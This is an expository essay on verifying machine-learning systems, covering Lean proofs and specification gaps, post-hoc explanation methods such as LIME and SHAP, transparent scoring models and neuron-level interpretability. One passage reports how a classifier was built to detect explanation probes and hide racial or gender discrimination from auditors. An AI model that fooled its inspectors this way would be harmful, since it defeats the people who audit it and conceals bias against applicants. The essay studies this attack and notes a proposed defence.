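The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the reader because experts had agreed on its formal statement long before anyone proved it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a false formal statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let a, b and c range over Lean's natural numbers. But those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

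That version is false, so a sound kernel rejects every attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is a more dangerous mistake. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a model can correctly prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

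The theorem about con-leche leaves a similar gap, since a checker that rejected everything would also never accept a contradiction. This gap showed up in practice, though it did no harm. Sutherland found that the versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean at the time could not process Alpöge's proof, because it used a kind of definition they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

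Some formal statements are too long to compare with a textbook in a minute. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of these definitions, and the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that they don't make it too easy, because an easier theorem could also be proved.

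Readers can also mistake what a piece of Lean code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

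Even when a formal theorem matches the written one, its proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the check succeeded even though the original argument was wrong.

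Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. But they argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps, so a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound elsewhere can rely only on the written argument.

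The Lean proof makes the theorem checkable, but it may not faithfully represent the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out an expert comparing one particular theorem with its formal version.

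An error in a specification can do more direct harm outside mathematics. For example, an infusion pump's software might come with a proof that it never delivers more than the maximum dose in the specification. If the person who wrote the specification used the adult maximum, the pump could give a child an overdose even though the proof is valid.

### Proofs about the model

A proof can be about a model or about one of its answers. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan. If the bank's rule is that repayments must not exceed 35% of income, a few lines of arithmetic can prove that this answer follows the rule. But the claim that the applicant would have defaulted can't be turned into a formal statement that anyone could have proved when the bank made its decision.

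The bank could instead prove that the network has some property on all inputs, for example that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. A proof can cover whole ranges of inputs at once, which testing cannot do even with a million applications. Suppose one part of the network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The result then lies between 0.6 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the final score that hold for every application in the range. The limits tend to become looser with each layer, so this method can fail to prove a property that the network has. Knowledge of the network's internal structure sometimes helps to tighten the limits.

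Such a property may be useful, but it doesn't make any particular decision right. For example, a network that gives every applicant the same low score satisfies the rule about income.

The bank may have bought its network and want to check how accurate it is. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes proofs that a model's error rate is within a small margin of the best that any model in a given class could achieve. For some classes, the number of test examples the buyer needs grows with the square root of the class's complexity, whereas the number needed to learn a model from scratch generally grows with the complexity itself. A class 10,000 times as complex would need only 100 times as many examples to verify. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so if the best model in the class is wrong about one applicant in five, a model that passes may be wrong slightly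 more often than that.

Cryptography can also prove that a given model produced a given output. The bank first publishes a fingerprint of the network's weights, which commits the bank to those weights without revealing them. For each application, it supplies a short proof that the network with those weights, given that input, produces that score. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the applicant can check it without learning the weights. The bank can't secretly switch to a cheaper network or change one person's score by hand.

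Like the proof about the maze solver in the first section, this proof covers only the calculation, so it would be equally valid if the network had learned to discriminate or if a clerk had entered the wrong income. It becomes more useful once a regulator has audited a network with that fingerprint, because the applicant can then confirm that the bank used the same network for her.

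## Post-hoc explanations and what they can establish

A refused applicant who knows that the bank used the audited network may still ask why it refused her. The usual answer is a post-hoc explanation. Most post-hoc methods are *feature attributions*, which score each input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in an image, by its importance to the output. Other methods look for a changed input that would have produced a different output, or for a set of inputs that guarantees the output she got.

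### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME can query the model but does not examine its internal workings. To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the words to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. For pictures, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

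In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which can be infinite if g uses more than, say, ten words. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in each copy. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) decreases as the copy's distance D from the original x increases. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 37%, and one at twice that distance has less than 2%.

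A weighted sum of patches can't explain some models, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' example of one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sum may also fit poorly if the model's output is highly nonlinear near the case, though LIME can measure the misfit and show it to the user.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's average output when only the features in S are known. Feature i then receives

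φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's default risk as 0.2 given no information about her, 0.5 given only her income, 0.3 given only her debt, and 0.9 given both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
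|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They proved that, among attributions that are weighted sums, only Shapley values combine it with two other reasonable properties: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

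The Shapley calculation doesn't use the outcome of the loan. If the applicant repays in full, 0.9 was a bad prediction, but income still gets 0.45 and debt 0.25. Shapley values therefore can't be used to detect a wrong prediction, whereas the greatest common divisor check in the previous section failed when the answer was wrong.

Exact calculation is slow, because 20 features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP estimates from a sample of them. It also needs a way to represent an unknown feature. A common shortcut is to fill in values from other people's records, as if the features were independent. This can produce impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

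A *gradient saliency map* is a heat map showing how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel x changed very slightly (the derivative ∂S/∂x). If the score has already levelled off, the derivative can be close to zero even for a pixel that mattered a lot. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank "baseline" image to the real one.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a debt of 8,000 instead of 15,000, the model would have approved the loan". Anyone who can query the model can check this by submitting the altered application, so a counterfactual is a certificate, though only of how the model behaves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a related logical concept, the *contrastive explanation*, as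 a smallest set of features that can change the prediction if they are free to vary while the rest stay fixed.

### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map that outlines the bird in a picture looks convincing even though an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network, would outline it too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

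Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that works from one of the network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network's layers, so they could not have helped anyone find a fault in the network. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge, because once the top layers were random, its pattern of positive and negative values bore almost no relation to the original, but a person looking at the map could still see the bird.

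*Sanity Checks* set a minimum standard, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, and researchers still use it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to maps from a new type of image classifier. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network in some way, but not that it accurately explains how the network reached its answer.

### A classifier built to pass inspection

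LIME and SHAP explanations depend on the model, but the methods probe it with artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that the two methods generate. Their classifier used a discriminatory rule on real records and a harmless rule on everything else.

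The attack was tested on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. LIME's explanations ranked the harmless feature first for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 afterwards.

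The attack was less effective against SHAP. With one harmless feature, it moved race or gender out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases. With two, it succeeded in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Disguising the classifier from SHAP also made it discriminate less consistently, because the detector sometimes mistook real records for artificial ones. The disguised classifier followed the discriminatory rule on 91% of the defendants but only 75% of the communities. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack.

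These particular classifiers decided purely by race or gender, so a table of their real decisions by group would have exposed them without any explanation. The attack is more worrying when the bias is subtler and the auditor relies on the explanations to find it. Auditors could also use an opponent that looks for misleading features, like Morgana in the Merlin-Arthur classifier.

### When methods disagree

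Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen "bankruptcy" count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The defendants' records had only seven features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on pictures divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients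 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture, was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, income adds 0.3 to the average prediction when it is the only known input, and removing income while keeping debt lowers the prediction by 0.6. The Shapley value is 0.45. All three numbers correctly describe the model. The results from the defendants' records fit this reading. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure the effect of small changes, agreed. So did Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, which both also depend on how far the input is from a baseline. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

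People who use these methods seldom treat them as answers to different questions. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but similar explanations can still be misleading.

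### Why an attribution can mislead about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's attribution to infer whether changing that feature would change the prediction can be no better than guessing. For example, someone who sees that income contributed 0.45 to her predicted risk can't reliably conclude that changing her income would change the prediction.

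Suppose a model uses only income to predict risk, and its average prediction is 0.2 but its prediction for one applicant is 0.9. Local accuracy then requires income's score to be 0.7. The score would be the same whether her predicted risk rises, falls or stays level as her income increases slightly, because it only measures the difference between her prediction and the average.

The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every method that has local accuracy and is *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, the method scores each effect on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For any score and any behaviour near the case, some model has both. Suppose a user looks only at the scores and tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling risk. Let sensitivity and specificity be her worst-case chances of recognising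 each kind. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, and the theorem rules out anything better. It assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family, which includes ordinary neural networks but not simple linear models.

This is a worst case, and networks trained in practice might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features that the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. So the plain gradient failed at a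 practical task on images even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

Querying the model directly works better than relying on a post-hoc explanation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the feature does, five random queries would detect this sensitivity 92% of the time, with no false alarms, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features would require about 20,000.

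#### A score of zero

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Létoffé and colleagues give a tiny model, with two binary features, for which that reading would be wrong.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, A alone determines the output, which is 1 whenever A is 1, whatever B is. The average output is 0.75 when neither value is known and 1.25 when only B is known. Learning A therefore raises the average by 0.25 if A comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if A comes after B. These two changes average to a Shapley value of 0 for A, while B gets 0.25.

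These values correctly divide the difference between 1 and 0.75, by definition, but they are backwards as a measure of which feature fixed the output. Létoffé and colleagues describe a corrected version, nuSHAP, that keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are enough to guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

A comparison of the top features chosen by SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets reported essentially no correlation. That description fits the results for handwritten digits, where the overlap averaged 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not those for a small set of flower measurements, where it averaged 0.84. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could violate it.

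### What recent work has confirmed and repaired

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports the warning about direction. It compares SHAP values for 116 features inside a neural network with the measured effect of adjusting each one. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated moderately with the size of its effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28. In the simpler of the two models tested, the sign of a feature's SHAP value had almost no relation to the direction of its effect.

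*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a proof, checked in Lean, that a ranking of features carrying nearly the same information cannot be both faithful to each retrained model and the same for all of them. Suppose income and monthly spending rise and fall together. A bank that retrains its model may get one that relies on income this year and one that relies on spending next year, with equal accuracy. Ranking income above spending in both years would then be wrong about the second model. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the conflict. An applicant whose "main reason" changes from one year to the next may therefore have received two faithful explanations.

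Researchers still lack a single test of faithfulness. One common test removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction drops, and another keeps only those features and measures how much of the prediction remains. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different measures rank the same two explanations in different orders. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with local accuracy pass this test automatically, so a pass is no evidence that the scores predict anything else.

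*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which requires that the scores predict the effect of altering the input in stated ways and that the model's training included inputs altered in those ways. The second condition addresses the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, because a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data may have little to do with how it treats real ones. It also means that users can't apply a faithful method to just any finished model, whereas the main attraction of LIME and SHAP was that they could be used this way.

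### Explanations with a guarantee

Logic-based explanations replace the scores with a provable claim. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Leaving out any one feature would break the guarantee. If income and debt form such a set for a refused applicant, the model would refuse everyone with her income and debt, whatever their age, address or sex.

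To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time. A feature stays free if the program can prove that the decision can't change, and goes back into the explanation if the program finds a counterexample. The program can't test each feature separately and then release all the harmless ones together. For example, if a model approves anyone with either a guarantor or a deposit, an applicant with both can lose either one and still be approved, but not both. Testing the features in a different order can produce a different minimal explanation, so one decision can have several.

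Slack and colleagues' trick doesn't work against an exact guarantee that a set of features fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. If changing only a defendant's race would change the decision, any set without race fails this test, because the altered record is a counterexample. A set that passes without race proves that changing race alone could not have changed this decision. It doesn't prove the same for other defendants, or rule out that features in the set stand in for race.

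One example is enough to establish a counterfactual, but a set of features is sufficient only if fixing them keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. Proving this for a neural network takes a lot of computation, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) identifies as a primary obstacle. The paper's method replaces the network with a much smaller one that outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

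*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bounds to release many features at once. On one network that reads handwritten digits, its method followed by an exact check produced explanations that averaged 114 of the 784 pixels and took 34 seconds. The best earlier method needed 160 pixels and 57 seconds. On a network for traffic signs, the fast part of the method took 7 seconds instead of 185 and found slightly smaller sets, though without proof that they were minimal. The method also produced explanations for a deeper network of a kind that exact methods alone can't yet handle.

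These guarantees may hold only for small changes to the other inputs. For the digits, the other pixels may each change by at most 5% of the brightness range, so a pixel outside the explanation could still matter if it changed from black to white. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee covers only the predicted class and not the model's confidence. A lender might learn that an applicant's income and debt guarantee a refusal without learning that the model's confidence is 99% for some of the applicants the explanation covers and 51% for others.

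The guarantee also does not show that the decision is right. If the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the same program will find a set of pixels that guarantees the output "1".

### What explanations are good for

A post-hoc explanation can show that a model gets right answers for bad reasons, even if it can't show that a given answer is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these words reached 69% on the web pages but scored only 89% on the original test, so a developer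 who looked only at the test scores would have chosen the worse model.

Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

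For this use, the explanation has to be faithful, but the answer doesn't have to be correct. Explaining a correctly labelled wolf reveals the classifier's reliance on snow as well as explaining a mislabelled husky does. There is also some direct evidence of faithfulness. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, it found more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. A large neural network would be a harder test.

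A developer can debug a model with an explanation that is only roughly faithful, because she can test what it suggests. If LIME highlights snow, she can paste snow behind some huskies and see whether the labels change. If they don't, she has lost only a few hours. Concluding that a model is sound because its explanation shows no suspicious feature is much riskier. An attribution method can give a score of zero to the feature that determined the output, and a dishonest company can keep a model's use of race out of the explanation. An auditor can therefore use an attribution as a lead, but to clear a model she needs stronger evidence, such as direct queries to the model, results for real groups of people, or a proof.

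Telling an applicant what to change also requires an explanation that is faithful to the model, specifically about the change she is considering. Shapley values are a poor basis for this advice, but a counterfactual is easy to confirm with one query and remains true as long as the bank keeps the same model. It holds whether or not the refusal was correct, so an applicant who would have repaid can get her loan by making the same change as one who would have defaulted. But if a clerk entered her income incorrectly, "earn 5,000 more" would describe the model faithfully and still be bad advice, because she needs the form corrected.

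The change may also reverse the model's decision without making the applicant more likely to repay. If closing an unused credit card turns a refusal into an approval, she has what she wanted, but the lender, who needs the prediction to be correct, may be taking the same risk as before.

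## Transparent models and inspection of a network's internals

A bank does not need LIME or SHAP if its model is simple enough for the applicant to work through herself. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that banks, courts and hospitals should use such transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

### The case against explaining black boxes

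Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or its owner keeps it secret. Her main objection is that an explanation of a black box is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which one.

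An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model described a pattern in the scores, so she would call it a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

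This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, but not against every explanation. A counterfactual claims only what the model would do with one changed input, and that claim can be exactly true.

Rudin's practical objections apply more widely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If a clerk mistypes 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the score can't notice them. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

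### What a transparent model looks like

The simplest kind is a *scoring system*, a short table of points. A lender's might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +1 |
| Less than a year in current job | +1 |
| Customer of the bank for over five years | −1 |

The bank converts the total s into a risk of default with the formula 1/(1 + e³⁻ˢ). A total of 1 means a risk of 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%. An applicant with a new job and a missed payment scores 3. If the missed payment is a clerk's mistake, she can see that her score should be 1.

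A *sparse decision tree* asks a few yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the risk, β₀ is a constant, and each curve f shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk. The scoring system is a special case in which every curve is a single step. A curve can also fall steeply as income rises to 30,000 and then level off, which a reader can see on a graph. But the model can't represent a debt that is dangerous only when income is unstable, unless its designer adds a term for that pair of features. A model with a hundred curves is only partly transparent, because a person can read each curve but can't keep track of the whole sum.

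### When simple models are accurate enough

Rudin argues that a transparent model can be as accurate as an opaque one, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful features, and she calls the common belief in a trade-off a myth. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions. Fixing those improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse ones.

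Her other main example is COMPAS, which she reports is no more accurate than a list of three rules based on age and number of past crimes. She adds that standard machine-learning methods predict arrests about equally well, which matters because matching COMPAS would mean little if better black boxes existed. Perhaps criminal records don't contain much information about future arrests beyond what the three rules use.

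This evidence comes from one researcher, mostly from her own field, and it depends on people having already done part of the job. In the grid project, they turned free-text repair tickets into meaningful features before the simple model used them. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. That is plausible for bail and credit, but much harder to believe for reading a scan or checking a long contract, since nobody has a table of points that can do either.

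A transparent model also doesn't let people check whether its forecast is right. An applicant with 4 points can confirm that the table gives her a 73% risk of default. But even if that figure is right on average, 27 in 100 people with her score will repay, and the table doesn't show whether she is one of them. If the bank derived the points from loans made during a recession, the risk may be wrong for everybody, even if they add up their points correctly. The table does let her dispute a particular fact or rule.

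### Finding parts and testing them

Nobody can follow the whole calculation of a large language model, which involves billions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the model's parts do. They look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a word the model is about to use. They then estimate how features affect one another and the output, and map these effects for a single answer in an *attribution graph*. Finally, they change a feature, run the model again and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

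Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced features in this way through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found that when the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 with a new tool. They trained one copy of the model to describe its *activations*, the lists of numbers inside it, in ordinary words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. They gave a description a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

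At the end of the couplet's first line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

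The intervention matters because the descriptions are unreliable. The reconstructions capture only 60–80% of the variation in the activations, and the descriptions often include invented details. One quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred from one word to the next were right more often than those that did not. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and they need separate evidence for claims about what the model was computing.

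### Are single neurons readable?

Neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number, are the obvious parts to study. Researchers had largely given up on them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the neurons' outputs into cleaner features, so their explanations described the second network's approximation of the first.

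Several results from 2026 suggest that sparse autoencoders were less necessary than they seemed. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%. An earlier project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

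Cammarata helped discover the original evidence for superposition, a "car" feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now thinks he and his collaborators misread it. Most of the remaining mixtures look to him like a single job that grew. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one considers a single job.

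In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this vagueness by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both when the text concerns the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, a pairing that looks random if one considers only what activates the neuron. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

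*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests whether written descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' behavior. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that is seldom active, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct predictions of activation.

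A network with too many neurons isn't readable, even if each neuron is. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

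Anthropic's interpretability team is putting less effort into explaining whole networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people catch less by reading their output.

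### Several accounts of the same network

A more basic objection is that several accounts may fit the same network equally well. Suppose one layer of a bank's network holds two numbers, u and v, and everything after it uses only their sum. One researcher finds that u stands for income and v for savings, and that the network adds them. Another finds that the layer holds a total, u + v, and a difference, u − v, and that the network later ignores the difference. Both accounts predict every output. Changing the layer's values doesn't show which account is right, because raising u by 1 and raising the total by 1 both have the effects that the accounts predict.

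Inspection can also find patterns where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted emotion, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false "discoveries". Méloux and colleagues point out that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

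They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. This addresses the salmon problem, because an explanation that fits a random network just as well fails the test. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations of the bank's network, because they make identical predictions. Researchers who work with neurons have a partial answer. A network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so neurons are units of the network's own calculation, whereas many other ways of dividing up the activations are chosen by the researcher.

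Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its methods by whether they help with tasks whose results it can test. On this view, two accounts that always make the same predictions are equally good, and ambiguity between accounts does harm only if they differ on untried cases. In the earlier maze example, "this unit detects mazes with a path" and "this unit detects a bright exit square" agree on every training picture, but only the second would help a user anticipate an error on a new maze.

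### What an audit can find

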